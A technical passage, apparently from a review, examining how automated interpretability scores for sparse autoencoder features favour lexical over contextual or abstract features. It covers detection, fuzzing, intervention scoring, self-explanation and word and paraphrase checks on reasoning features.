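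McCann proposes a *discrimination score*, which tests whether a feature's description distinguishes it from its closest neighbours. For each neighbour, researchers would collect pairs of texts, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only the neighbour. The score is the share of pairs in which the scorer, using the description, gives a higher probability to the text that activates the feature. If the description is "plural nouns" and this is true of both features, the score would be about 0.5, however well the description predicts each of them separately. McCann hasn't run the test. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, it would take roughly 32 times as much computation as a single detection score.

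EleutherAI also tested descriptions by having a language model write ten new examples from each one and counting how many activated the feature. Given the broad description of "stop", the model would use the word in many different contexts, and most of its sentences would not activate the feature. Across 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features, a significant fraction produced no sentences that activated the feature. The model may have written poor examples, or the descriptions may have left out necessary context. EleutherAI planned to use this test to find context-dependent features whose descriptions are too broad. That would give a direct breakdown by kind of feature, but EleutherAI did not report one.

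Harder negatives would probably widen the gap between lexical features and the rest. A scorer can check for the word "stop" even in very similar texts, so a truly lexical feature with a correct description loses little. A contextual feature with an incomplete description loses a lot, and a feature for sarcasm may too if its description also fits ordinary rudeness. Harder negatives would therefore test descriptions better, but they could make a dictionary's average score depend even more on its share of lexical features. Absorption is an exception, because a feature for "starts with S" that stays inactive on "short" would lose points if the negatives contained "short".

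### Strong examples and the whole range

Paulo and colleagues warn that using only the strongest examples to write and score descriptions affects which kinds of description get high scores. Suppose a description fits the strongest 60% of a feature's range of activity and no inactive text. Its balanced accuracy is 0.80 over the whole range, but 1 if the test uses only the stronger half. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes its active examples only from the stronger half, so its scores don't count errors on the weaker half.

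Across several hundred features, Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive text but missed more of the weakly active examples. A test limited to strong examples wouldn't have shown these misses.

A task that doesn't use descriptions gives a clearer view of weak activity. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) showed people five excerpts with some tokens marked in each, and asked them to pick the one that didn't activate a feature. The other four all came from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. Accuracy was 64% overall and 78% for the strongest activity, compared with 20% for guessing. For the features that were easiest overall, accuracy stayed above 75% even at their weakest activity, while it fell more sharply for the others. Leaving out weak examples therefore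 raises scores most for features of middling clarity.

In a variation, all five excerpts activated the feature, and the intruder differed only in how strongly it did so. When one weakly activating excerpt was hidden among four of the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time. Weak activations therefore often look different from strong ones, even to a reader without a description of the feature.

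It isn't clear that this favours lexical features in particular. A feature that is active only on "Pier" gains little, because it has no unrelated weak activity that could be hidden. A feature that is strongest on one word and weakly active on unrelated words gains a lot, but so does an abstract feature whose theme is clear only when it is strongly active. The effect seems to depend more on how well a feature's weak activity matches its strong activity than on whether the feature is lexical or abstract.

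### Windows of a few dozen tokens

A feature's activity at a token can depend on anything earlier in the text, but explainers and scorers usually get only a short excerpt. Paulo and colleagues used 32 tokens. Chen examined stored tests of GPT-2 features that used 17-token windows. In 91.3% of the active examples, the most active token was in the middle. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the eight tokens after the middle one can't affect the feature's activity there. That leaves only eight earlier tokens that could matter, and an opening parenthesis is often further back.

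Paulo and colleagues say that such short excerpts make it harder to identify features with complex patterns, and that they expect features active over longer contexts to be important. But the scores didn't change significantly when they varied the excerpt length, which may mean that few features need more than 32 tokens of context.

But scores could also stay level with longer windows if the descriptions leave out the context. Suppose a feature is active on "bank" only in texts about rivers, and 60% of the active excerpts are long enough to show this context. A scorer given the correct description would accept only those excerpts, so the description would score 0.80. With random negatives, the description "the word *bank*" would score close to 1. An explainer chosen or trained for high scores would therefore write the wrong description. Longer windows would raise only the correct description's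 score, so the average would hardly change if most descriptions mentioned only the word.

Random negatives make wrong descriptions score too high, and short windows make correct ones score too low. Both favour descriptions that name a word and leave out its context, but together they could raise or lower a dictionary's average score.

### Marked tokens and whole passages

One would expect fuzzing to suit lexical features, because it marks individual tokens, and detection to suit features for a topic or style, because it tests whole excerpts. Paulo and colleagues describe four features for which two tests disagree strongly. Two of these examples use *embedding scoring*, in which a small model turns the description and each excerpt into vectors. The score depends on whether the active excerpts are closer to the description than the inactive ones.

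| What the description covers | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs that link a subject to more information | fuzzing 0.90 | detection 0.43 |
| Web addresses with query parameters | fuzzing 0.97 | simulation 0.19 |
| Conjunctions and logical operators | simulation 0.73 | embedding 0.43 |
| Words that join clauses or indicate movement | embedding 0.74 | simulation 0.04 |

The feature for conjunctions is active on "plus" in the examples given. A scorer can easily find that word in a sentence, but sentences with "plus" have no common topic for an embedding to pick up. By contrast, most of the active passages for the movement feature mention motion, but the scorer couldn't predict which tokens would activate it. In a sentence that contained "to close down", the scorer chose "waited" and a different "to". A description can therefore capture the theme of the passages fairly well and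 still get a simulation score of 0.04.

The feature for linking verbs shows that fuzzing can be too lenient. It is mostly active on "is", and the scorer accepted "is" when it was marked. In detection, where no words are marked, the scorer rejected sentences that activate the feature and accepted others that don't, including one with "is better in the long run". Paulo and colleagues conclude that the description is specific enough about the tokens but too vague about the context. The problem showed up in detection because "is" is common enough to appear in randomly chosen sentences that don't activate the feature.

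The correlations between tests partly support the division. Fuzzing and simulation, which concern individual tokens, agree fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70. In the same comparison, Paulo and colleagues included two more tests that, like detection, concern whole passages. These are embedding scoring and *surprisal scoring*, which measures how much a description helps a language model predict the excerpt. Correlations among the three passage tests range from 0.62 to 0.79. Most correlations between a token test and a passage test are much lower, from 0.20 to 0.44, and the correlation between detection and simulation is at the top of that range.

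The exception is fuzzing and detection, which agree slightly better than fuzzing and simulation do. In a later version of the paper, with 800 features, fuzzing correlated about equally with simulation (0.75) and detection (0.73). Fuzzing is best seen as lying between the other two. It focuses on tokens, as simulation does, but it shares detection's yes-or-no format and use of active excerpts from the whole range. EleutherAI's early tests also suggest that scorers don't always use the marks. The scorer recognised correctly marked excerpts, but EleutherAI reported that fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples", as one would expect if the scorer judged the passage as a whole.

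These correlations don't show that fuzzing favours lexical features, because Paulo and colleagues didn't sort the features by kind. A better test would subtract each feature's detection score from its fuzzing score and check whether the difference is larger for features with low token entropy.

Some versions of the tests contain clues that make lexical features predictable without any description. In the stored tests that Chen examined, active examples had 1.9 marks on average and negatives had 3.6. A rule that used only the number of marks had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, and one that answered yes whenever the middle token was marked reached 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. In simulation on the same excerpts, always predicting activity in the middle gave an average correlation of 0.73. By Chen's formula, this rule scores exactly 1 if the middle token is the only active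 one in every window and is always equally active. Clean lexical features come close to meeting this condition, unlike features whose activity is spread over a phrase.

There is little evidence that scorers exploit these clues. In the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the language models rarely followed it. Chen also ran simulation with one scorer on 49 features, with and without the position clue. Scores were lower without it for 44 features, perhaps partly because the windows were also longer, but the two rankings of features had a correlation of 0.73. So the clues make the level of a score hard to interpret, but Chen doesn't find that they change which features score highest.

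A judge's instructions can favour one kind of feature much more openly. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tells its judge to treat the marked tokens as the main evidence and not to reward a description of the whole sentence's topic. A feature for legal writing would have trouble passing, even if its description were accurate. By contrast, *Beyond Token Scale* uses contexts of 128 tokens and tells both the explainer and the scorer not to look for a trigger token. Each set of instructions makes sense for the features its paper studies, but the two papers' rates can't be compared.

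### The contrastive and sort evaluations

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes two tests that replace the written description with examples of a feature's activity. The *contrastive evaluation* starts with a list of concepts, such as sarcasm, the colour blue or the number 7. For each concept, a language model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible in content, wording and structure, except that only one involves the concept. Claude then sees examples of a feature that is active on just one of the sentences, and predicts which. Random guessing would be right half the time.

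Anthropic designed this test because features often behaved less consistently than their interpretations suggested. For instance, a feature that seemed to be about flowers might be active on a description of one kind of flower but not another. The close match between the sentences makes the test strict for contextual features. If "stop" appears in both sentences but only one has "don't" before it, noticing that the feature is active on "stop" doesn't help. The test is much easier for a purely lexical feature, which can be active on only one sentence if its word appears only there, because Claude can find that word in the examples.

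In the *sort evaluation*, Claude sees the strongest examples of two features and decides which feature a further example belongs to. Part of the motivation was that dictionaries contain clusters of features that seem to represent similar concepts but are active in different contexts. But one of the versions Anthropic selected for its comparison paired features at random. This version has the same weakness as random negatives, because two random features usually have little in common and Claude can often tell them apart by the words alone.

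Anthropic used these tests to compare six designs of sparse autoencoder on a medium-sized model, with Claude 3 Haiku making the predictions. The newer designs scored better than the standard one, but the differences among the newer ones were too small to interpret. Anthropic didn't report results by kind of feature. It could have grouped the contrastive results by concept fairly easily, since the concepts range from apples and chairs to foreshadowing and theory of mind.

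When choosing its measures, Anthropic kept those that improved as the autoencoder's training loss fell, because it was confident that a lower loss meant better features. But as Dooms and Wilhelm argued, an autoencoder can lower its loss by adding features for common words and phrases. A test on which lexical features do well could therefore pass this check.

### People, language models and scoring without descriptions

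Paulo and Belrose's intruder task comes closest to measuring a feature's clarity separately from the quality of its description. They did the task themselves on 105 features from four layers of a small model, SmolLM2 135M. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on only one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, though the features were mostly easier for them than for Claude.

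Across these features, human accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing scores and 0.48 with detection scores. Fuzzing may be the better measure of interpretability, but the similar format may explain part of the agreement, since the intruder task and fuzzing both use marked tokens.

A further experiment supports this second explanation. Paulo and Belrose also measured whether a feature's active excerpts have similar embeddings. Scores from an embedding model that wasn't trained to understand the marks had a correlation of 0.42 with human accuracy and 0.50 with fuzzing. After they trained an embedding model on marked examples, these correlations rose to 0.78 and 0.87, while the correlation with detection fell from 0.60 to 0.52. Attention to the marked tokens evidently accounts for much of what fuzzing and the intruder task have in common.

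The intruder task removes errors made by the explainer, but it is probably still easier for features with repeated words. If four excerpts have "stop" marked and the fifth has "about" marked, a reader can pick out the fifth without noticing that "don't" comes before every "stop". This limits what the task can show about lexical features. A feature for sarcasm may have four different tokens marked, so the reader has to work out what the passages share. The intruder also comes from text that activates other features, and it need not resemble the other four excerpts. Paulo and Belrose report results by activation strength and not by kind of feature, so their data don't show how large the advantage from repeated words is.

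Any such breakdown would need many features, because individual scores are unstable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two models repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time, and calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. When they drew new active examples from the same texts, this share was close to zero for simulation, 0.18 and 0.07 in the two models for detection, and 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing. When they only reworded the descriptions, it was above 0.8 for detection but about 0.25 for fuzzing. They consider detection the most stable test overall and advise against relying on fuzzing alone, although fuzzing agreed better with people in Paulo and Belrose's comparison.

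With a share of 0.18, a single detection score is a poor measure of a particular feature. Averaging ten draws would raise the share to about 0.69, according to the standard formula for repeated measurements. Averages over many features vary much less. In the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. A few hundred features sorted by kind might therefore be enough to compare lexical features with the rest. A larger sample would reduce the random error, but it wouldn't correct for random negatives or short windows, which affect contextual features the same way in every sample.

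## How contextual and abstract features receive wrong labels

An explanation score depends on the description as much as on the feature. When a word activates a feature only under a certain condition, some descriptions give just the word or just the condition. Other features have a clear pattern only in what the model writes next, not in their input. A few seem to follow a different subject in each passage, so it is unclear what a correct label would be.

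### Labels that give half of the pattern

When "stop" is marked in every excerpt, an explainer can easily miss the "don't" before it. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give one reason in *SAE Interprets MoE*, where they labelled features of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. A feature's strongest examples were often very similar, which led the explainer to describe their literal wording. The researchers therefore gave it five of the strongest examples and five drawn at random from the rest of the feature's activity.

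The missing condition can also be a narrower topic. *SAEExplainer* tests labels as EleutherAI did, by checking whether texts written from them activate the feature. For one feature of Llama 3.1 8B, the label "references to naval ships and their specifications" scored 0. A later label scored 1 after adding shipbuilding, the Royal Navy and the cancellation and fate of ships. The first label would probably do well on detection with random negatives.

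Labels this broad seem to be common. On this test, Neuronpedia's default labels for two layers of Gemma 2 9B, written by GPT-4o-mini, scored 21% and 28%, while labels by GPT-5 scored 39% and 49%. Paulo and colleagues had found little difference between good explainers on fuzzing and detection, so a better explainer may help mostly with details that those tests don't measure.

The test rewards labels that list many possible triggers. One feature's label mentions the programming language Dart, two of its files and several technical terms. A text that combined nearly all of these activated the feature at a strength of 135.5, compared with a recorded maximum of 80.6. This shows that something in the label activates the feature, but not which terms matter. The explainer's training rewarded labels whose texts produced strong activity, which encouraged it to list as many triggers as possible.

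A label can also make a feature look more abstract than it is by being too general. Another feature of Llama 3.1 8B responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 labelled it "third-person singular present-tense verbs". "Hates" is such a verb, but a sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" didn't activate the feature at all. The same error is more consequential when researchers label lexical features as reasoning.

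Anthropic's labelling tool, based on Claude, described the feature for "of" in phrases about colour as "Color, shade, hue, tint, pigment", which leaves out the word "of". Readers would expect the feature to be active on "blue". The label would probably do fairly well on detection, since the active passages do mention colours, but badly on fuzzing, where the marked word is "of". A label that names only the word tends to do well on fuzzing but badly on detection. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test. *FADE* (2025), which combines four measures of how well a description fits a feature, also found that methods relying on a single measure often give incomplete or misleading descriptions.

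### Features that are easier to describe by their output

Paulo and colleagues define an *output feature* as one whose effect on the model's output is easy to explain in words. Their example is the feature mentioned earlier that promotes words about reputation. It is active where such words are likely to come next, which could be in a text about a politician, a restaurant or a brand of shoes. An explainer that describes the feature by its inputs would have to work out what the model is about to write, which means approximating everything the model has computed up to the feature's layer. This gets harder as models become more capable, though the feature's effect on the output may remain simple.

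Intervention scoring tests descriptions of this effect. Paulo and colleagues took 40 passages that activate a feature and cut each one off at the first active token. For ten of them, they increased the feature's activity and showed the explainer which next tokens had become more likely. They kept the other thirty to compare the model's continuations with and without the increase. As a formula, the score is

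$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a passage, $i$ is a continuation with the increase and $g$ is one without it. The scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, assigns the description $z$ a probability $p$ after each continuation. If the probability of "reputation" is 1% after $g$ and 4% after $i$, that passage contributes $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

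A large enough increase makes any feature easy to explain, because the model then produces much the same words whatever the passage is about. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared features at equal strength, which they defined as

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_I(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the model's next-token probabilities with the increase ($p_I$) and without it ($p$). For each feature, they searched for the increase that gave the desired $\sigma$.

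At layer 32 of 42, shuffling descriptions between features lowered the intervention scores, and features from a random autoencoder also scored lower, so the score depends on both the feature and its label. But nearly all features in the early layers had low scores. The method therefore mainly recovers features close to the output and is of little use for early features that depend on context.

An output feature isn't necessarily abstract, either. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found features near the end of Gemma 2 2B that promote or suppress tokens with the same first letter. One is active on 16% of all tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. The tokens that activate it probably look random, so input-based tests would underrate how clear the feature is. But they wouldn't be missing a concept, because the feature's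 output is about spelling.

There is a cheaper way to find the tokens that a feature promotes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, treated the feature's decoder direction $v$ as if it were the model's final activations:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v).$$

LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns its final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The explainer received the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens, but no activating texts.

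Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a judge choose which of three sets of texts matched a label. The model had written one set with the labelled feature strengthened and the other two with other features strengthened. For one group of features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with labels based on activating texts and 57% with labels based on promoted tokens, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels based on activating texts did better on a second test, which measured how well labels describe what activates a feature. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

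Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active in sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war. Neither description is enough alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers also took 100 features and compared by hand the label based on each feature's activating texts with the label based on its promoted tokens, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, as with the war feature. For another 23%, the promoted tokens suggested a broader concept than the activating texts did. The labels for the remaining 13% had no clear relation.

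The broader concepts may partly result from the form of the evidence, because an explainer given a list of words without their surrounding sentences can do little more than name a category that covers them. Still, these labels had passed both tests, so many features evidently have an accurate input label that leaves out part of what they do.

The reverse problem appears in *SAEExplainer*, which trained an explainer by rewarding labels that led to texts that activate the feature. At 70% and 90% of the way through Gemma 2 9B, the explainer's labels still described the input well but described the output steadily worse. Yet Paulo and colleagues found that effects on the output were easiest to explain in the later layers of the same model. So the score probably declined more because of what the explainer learned to describe than because of the features.

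### Features whose content changes with the passage

Sun and colleagues studied *dense* features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many come in pairs that point in almost opposite directions. In the middle layers, some of these features stay active over long stretches of text, and activity often switches from one member of a pair to the other when the main topic changes. One pair at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B seemed to follow facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues call such features *context-binding* because they seem to bind to whatever ideas a passage contains.

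To test this, they had the model continue a text normally and with each member of a pair strengthened in turn. A judge compared each continuation with examples of text that activated the two members, and either chose the member it matched or answered "unclear". For the casino pair, the judge answered "unclear" 4% of the time when the examples came from the same text and 71% when they came from other texts. Across the eleven pairs on which strengthening worked best, it answered "unclear" 2 to 5% of the time with examples from the same text and 53 to 80% with examples from other texts.

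Some of this gap would probably appear for any feature, even one with a single fixed meaning, because a continuation of a text about a casino resembles the rest of that text more than it resembles texts on other subjects. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs could represent general properties that are hard to interpret. Running the same test on features with a known, fixed meaning would show how much of the gap needs another explanation.

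The usual labelling procedure takes excerpts from many texts, so for the casino pair an explainer would see casinos, healthcare and dozens of other subjects, and would probably write a vague label. If these features bind to the context, a vague label is more accurate than any specific topic. The best label might be "one of the subjects this passage is currently about". But this would score badly, because a scorer couldn't use it to work out which feature in the pair follows which subject in a new passage. The low score would correctly show that no fixed description predicts the feature, but not that the feature is noise.

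Alternatively, the explainer may have missed a general distinction. In both printed texts, one member tracks a background subject (the casino, healthcare) and the other tracks something people are doing (looking for a buyer, holding a press conference). Two texts are too few to establish this pattern, but if it held elsewhere, the explainer would have given a vague label when a precise one was available.

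A modified scoring task could help decide between these explanations. The scorer would read the first half of a passage with the feature's activity marked, then predict its activity in the second half. If what the feature tracks depends on the passage, the scorer should predict well with the marked half and poorly without it, regardless of the description. If the feature follows a general distinction, a good description alone should be enough to predict its activity in a new passage.

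Context-binding features are too few to have much effect on an interpretability rate. Sun and colleagues found only about a hundred dense features at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and they could explain less than half of the dense features they studied. But dense features are active so often that they may matter more to the model than their number suggests.

### Asking the model to define its own feature

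All of these problems arise when an outside explainer works from examples. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, had the model under study write the description instead. They asked it for the meaning of the word "X", but replaced an early layer's activations at "X" with the feature's decoder direction, multiplied by a number called the scale. The model then completed the sentence "The meaning of the word X is" as if the direction were a word. This method needs no activating texts or larger model.

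If the scale is too small, the model gives explanations that contradict each other, and if it is too large, it gives generic ones that would fit any word. The best scale varies between features, so Kharlapenko and colleagues generated explanations at 32 scales and developed measures to choose among them.

They checked 100 features of Gemma 2B for which a language model had judged that the self-explanation and Neuronpedia's label disagreed. When they accepted any definition of the right concept, only the self-explanation was correct for 33 features and only Neuronpedia's label for 9. Under a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. Neuronpedia's labels were not a strong baseline, because GPT-3.5 wrote them from a handful of each feature's strongest examples.

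The two standards give such different results because self-explanation often conveys a word's meaning without naming the word. For instance, one feature is strongly active on "compile" and weakly active on some synonyms. Neuronpedia's label named the word, while the model described the broader idea. For a feature active on words that begin with "Char", the explanations were about gifts (presumably from "charity") and charming things. Asking the model to repeat "X" instead of defining it worked better for this feature. Self-explanation therefore tends to make lexical features look like features for meanings, which is the opposite error from a label that names a word and misses the concept.

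This doesn't make it good at contextual features, as Anthropic found when reproducing the method. The first two features in the table come from an 18-layer model, and the features for "sheet" and ".bind(" come from Claude 3 Sonnet.

| What the feature is active on | The model's explanation |
|---|---|
| "big", as in "an old, big building" | big |
| Sport | the activity of the body in a sport |
| "sheet" in the context of spreadsheets | a thin, flat piece of material |
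| The opening bracket of ".bind(" in code | to tie or fasten |
| "of" in phrases about colour | none at any scale tried |

For "sheet" and ".bind(", the model defined the ordinary word and left out the context. One possible reason is that a feature for a word in a certain context has a direction close to that of the word itself, just as context changes a token's activations only slightly. The method also prompts the model for the meaning of a word, which suits "sport" but not a preposition that matters only because a colour comes next. A feature for "Jordan" in references to Michael Jordan had mixed results. The explanation was "to go" at a scale of 10 and "the greatest of all time", without his name, at 410. Anthropic found that the method worked better in earlier layers and succeeded less often on larger models.

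Later versions train the model for the task. *SAEVerbalizer* fine-tunes a language model to explain the directions inserted into it. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, left the model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which in its simplest form turns a direction $h$ into

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

before inserting it. The number $\alpha$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every feature. Training adjusts them so that the model becomes more likely to produce existing labels for known features.

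For features of Llama 3.1 8B, 47.6% of the texts written from the best adapter's labels activated the feature, compared with 41.1% of those written from the original labels and their paraphrases. On detection, the best adapter's labels only matched the original ones. Pepper and colleagues found that $b$ accounted for about 85% of the improvement in predicting the training labels. Because $b$ doesn't depend on the feature, most of that improvement must come from learning how to respond and what labels usually look like. An adapter trained on labels that leave out the context may well learn to leave it out too.

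The appeal of self-explanation depends partly on what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model stores information about its own computation. Explainers that start from a copy of the model under study usually work better than those that start from another model, which supports the hypothesis. But the review also cites work showing that standard benchmarks for such explainers can be solved without access to the model's internals. A correct answer on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that the explainer read it from the model's activations.

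### Hints about outputs and depth

Current labelling prompts are meant to prevent these errors by giving an outside explainer more evidence. Neuronpedia's version, described in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025), shows the explainer the tokens that a feature promotes and the tokens that directly follow its strongest activations. For one feature, the older method had produced a mixture of locations, political words and code. The promoted tokens were all cities, and the new label is "cities".

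Another feature had the label "citation numbers", and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet hadn't found a better one. In every example shown, the token after the strongest activation was "8", so the new label is "say 8". This is more precise, but Lin notes that the tokens the feature promotes had nothing to do with 8. The examples show that the feature is active before an 8, but it would take an intervention to show that it makes the model write one, as the word "say" implies.

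Zhuo and colleagues go further by giving the explainer, GPT-5.5, the layer's number and telling it that shallow layers tend to have surface features, middle layers abstract ones, and deep layers features that shape the output. They also show it ten tokens the feature promotes and ten it suppresses. Extra help may be useful in the middle layers. When *SAEExplainer* was tested at five depths of Gemma 2 9B, all three of its main scores peaked at 30% of the depth and fell at the halfway point.

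A hint to expect abstract features may bias the explainer towards abstract labels. Zhuo and colleagues describe the hint as a tiebreaker that clear evidence should override, and they allow the answer "Uninterpretable". But a tiebreaker can have a large effect if ties are common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of a layer's 1,000 features are clearly lexical, 300 are clearly abstract and 400 fit either reading. If the hint decides every tie, 700 features get abstract labels when the prompt places the layer in the middle of the model, but only 300 when it places the same layer near the start. Using such labels as evidence that middle layers are more abstract would be circular.

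Zhuo and colleagues don't use them that way. They sorted features by which of the model's 128 *experts*, subnetworks that each process only some tokens, contribute most to them. The labels they report are all from layer 30 of 48, so every feature had the same hint, and the hint can't easily explain why the experts differ. The hint also didn't make everything sound abstract, since their summaries of what individual experts do include "punctuation and text formatting" and "comma separated lists and numeric sequences". But these summaries don't show how many individual labels would have been different without the hint.

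The required label style can also make labels ambiguous. In its prompt, Neuronpedia asks for "story" instead of "tokens related to the word 'story'", and Zhuo and colleagues forbid labels of the form "xxx words" or "xxx tokens" in theirs. Short labels are easier to read, but "story" could mean the word or the concept, so a lexical feature can have a label that sounds abstract even if the explainer identified it correctly.

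Researchers could measure the effect of a depth hint by labelling the same features twice, once with the true depth and once with a false one, and testing every label that changed. In *SAGE* (2025), an agent labels a feature by proposing several explanations, testing them on the model and revising them. A misleading hint should do less harm there, because it only suggests a hypothesis to test. The feature for "Hates" is at layer 15 of a model with 32 layers, where a depth hint would favour an abstract reading such as the one about verbs. A single sentence with three other verbs cast serious doubt on that reading.

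## Tests of whether a feature follows the words or the meaning

The sentence with three other verbs was a good test of the "Hates" feature because it kept what the label described and changed the word. The reverse test would keep the word and remove what the label describes, for instance by using "Hates" as a surname. Together, they test whether a feature responds to particular words or to their meaning.

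### The two-sided test

The *word check* tests a feature on text that contains the words that usually activate it but lacks the meaning that its label describes. The *paraphrase check* uses text that expresses that meaning in different words. An abstract label is justified only if the feature is inactive in the word check and active in the paraphrase check.

For the label "health hazards" and the word "asbestos", the word check could use a sentence about growing up in Asbestos, a Quebec town that was renamed in 2020. The paraphrase check could describe a mineral dust that scars the lungs, without naming it.

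| What the feature responds to | Word check | Paraphrase check |
|---|---|---|
| "asbestos" | active | inactive |
| "asbestos", only in health warnings | inactive | inactive |
| health hazards | inactive | active |
| any of 300 words for health hazards | active | active if a new word is on the list |

Neither check is enough on its own. The contextual feature in the second row passes the word check, and the list in the last row can pass the paraphrase check if the paraphrase only swaps one hazard word for another. A description that avoids all the usual words is therefore a better test than a synonym.

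A feature can fail the paraphrase check without being defective. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that a lexical feature need not stay active when the words change, but a grammatical feature should track its contrast across different words. The check tests a feature's label, so the same feature can fail under one label and pass under another.

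### Candidate features for reasoning

Ma and colleagues applied both checks to features that seem to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by comparing activity on texts that contain step-by-step reasoning with activity on other texts, and keeping the features with the largest differences. But the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary and style, so a feature that is active only on "wait" would stand out if the word appears more often in the reasoning texts.

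Choosing features because they differ between two groups can also make the groups look more separate than they are. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares features of Llama 3.1 8B on good and bad solutions, using a silhouette score, which is 1 for fully separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap. The chosen features scored 0.79, but the full set scored 0.005. The paper attributes the increase to the selection, and much of the remaining difference to whether a solution was complete.

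For their candidates, Ma and colleagues used passages of up to 64 tokens from ordinary text and from two reasoning collections, one of worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and one of step-by-step answers to general questions. They took each feature's strongest activity in a passage and compared the averages for the two kinds of text with a measure called Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_R - \bar{a}_N}{s}.$$

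Here $\bar{a}_R$ is the average for reasoning texts, $\bar{a}_N$ is the average for other texts, and $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups. In each run, the 100 features with the largest $d$ became the candidates. Their average $d$ ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the 14 main runs, which covered seven model-layer combinations and both reasoning collections.

### Inserting a few tokens

For the word check, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short sequences on which each candidate feature was most active, and inserted a few of them into 500 ordinary passages. They did this in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or inserting two pairs of tokens. They then calculated $d$ again, between the altered passages and unaltered ones, and classified each feature by its largest effect from any of the eight methods.

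| Class | Effect of the insertion | Average share of candidates | Range over the 14 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of at least 0.8 | 44% | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% | 10–55% |

The paper's main estimate, that 45 to 90% of candidates are sensitive to inserted tokens, combines the first three classes, so it includes weak effects. If activity followed a normal distribution, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that a random altered passage activates the feature more than a random unaltered one 56% of the time, compared with 50% for no effect. A $d$ of 0.8 would raise this to 71%.

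The figure also leaves out some of the 22 configurations that the paper reports. In four runs on two Gemma 2 models, only 43 to 56% of candidates were sensitive, and 1 to 8% were in the strictest class. In two runs that ranked the candidates by other measures, 95 and 96% were sensitive. Reasoning candidates evidently depend on tokens to very different degrees across models and their autoencoders.

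Taking the best of eight methods makes the effects look larger, but it probably adds few false positives. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so chance would rarely produce a value of 0.2 even in eight attempts. The baseline is a bigger concern. Ma and colleagues compared the altered passages with unaltered ones, not with passages that had random tokens inserted, so part of the effect could come from inserting any tokens at all. In the one run for which they compare the methods, putting tokens at the start worked best for about 70% of features. Putting random tokens there would be an easy control.

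It is more useful to know how much of a feature's response to reasoning texts the tokens explain than whether they have any effect. In Gemma 3 4B at layer 17, the insertions had an average $d$ of 1.40 with the mathematics collection, compared with 0.91 for the reasoning texts. These values use different standard deviations, but a few tokens seem to have been enough to reproduce the contrast. In Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, the insertions had a smaller effect than the reasoning texts (0.54 against 0.84).

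For that second run, Ma and colleagues report that the inserted tokens raised activity to the level of reasoning texts. This is nearly true of the means, which were 417 for ordinary passages, 550 with the tokens and 558 for reasoning texts. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure the tokens account for only about a third of the gap between ordinary passages and reasoning texts. A few very active features probably dominate the means.

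A feature that responds to inserted tokens may also track reasoning, since "therefore" keeps some of its meaning wherever it appears. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could respond both to a word typical of reasoning and to some aspect of reasoning itself.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

The context-dependent candidates had passed this version of the word check, so Ma and colleagues tested them further with Gemini 3 Pro. The model read examples of a feature's activity, proposed what the feature detects, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that contained no reasoning but should still activate the feature. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning text, meant to keep the reasoning without activating the feature.

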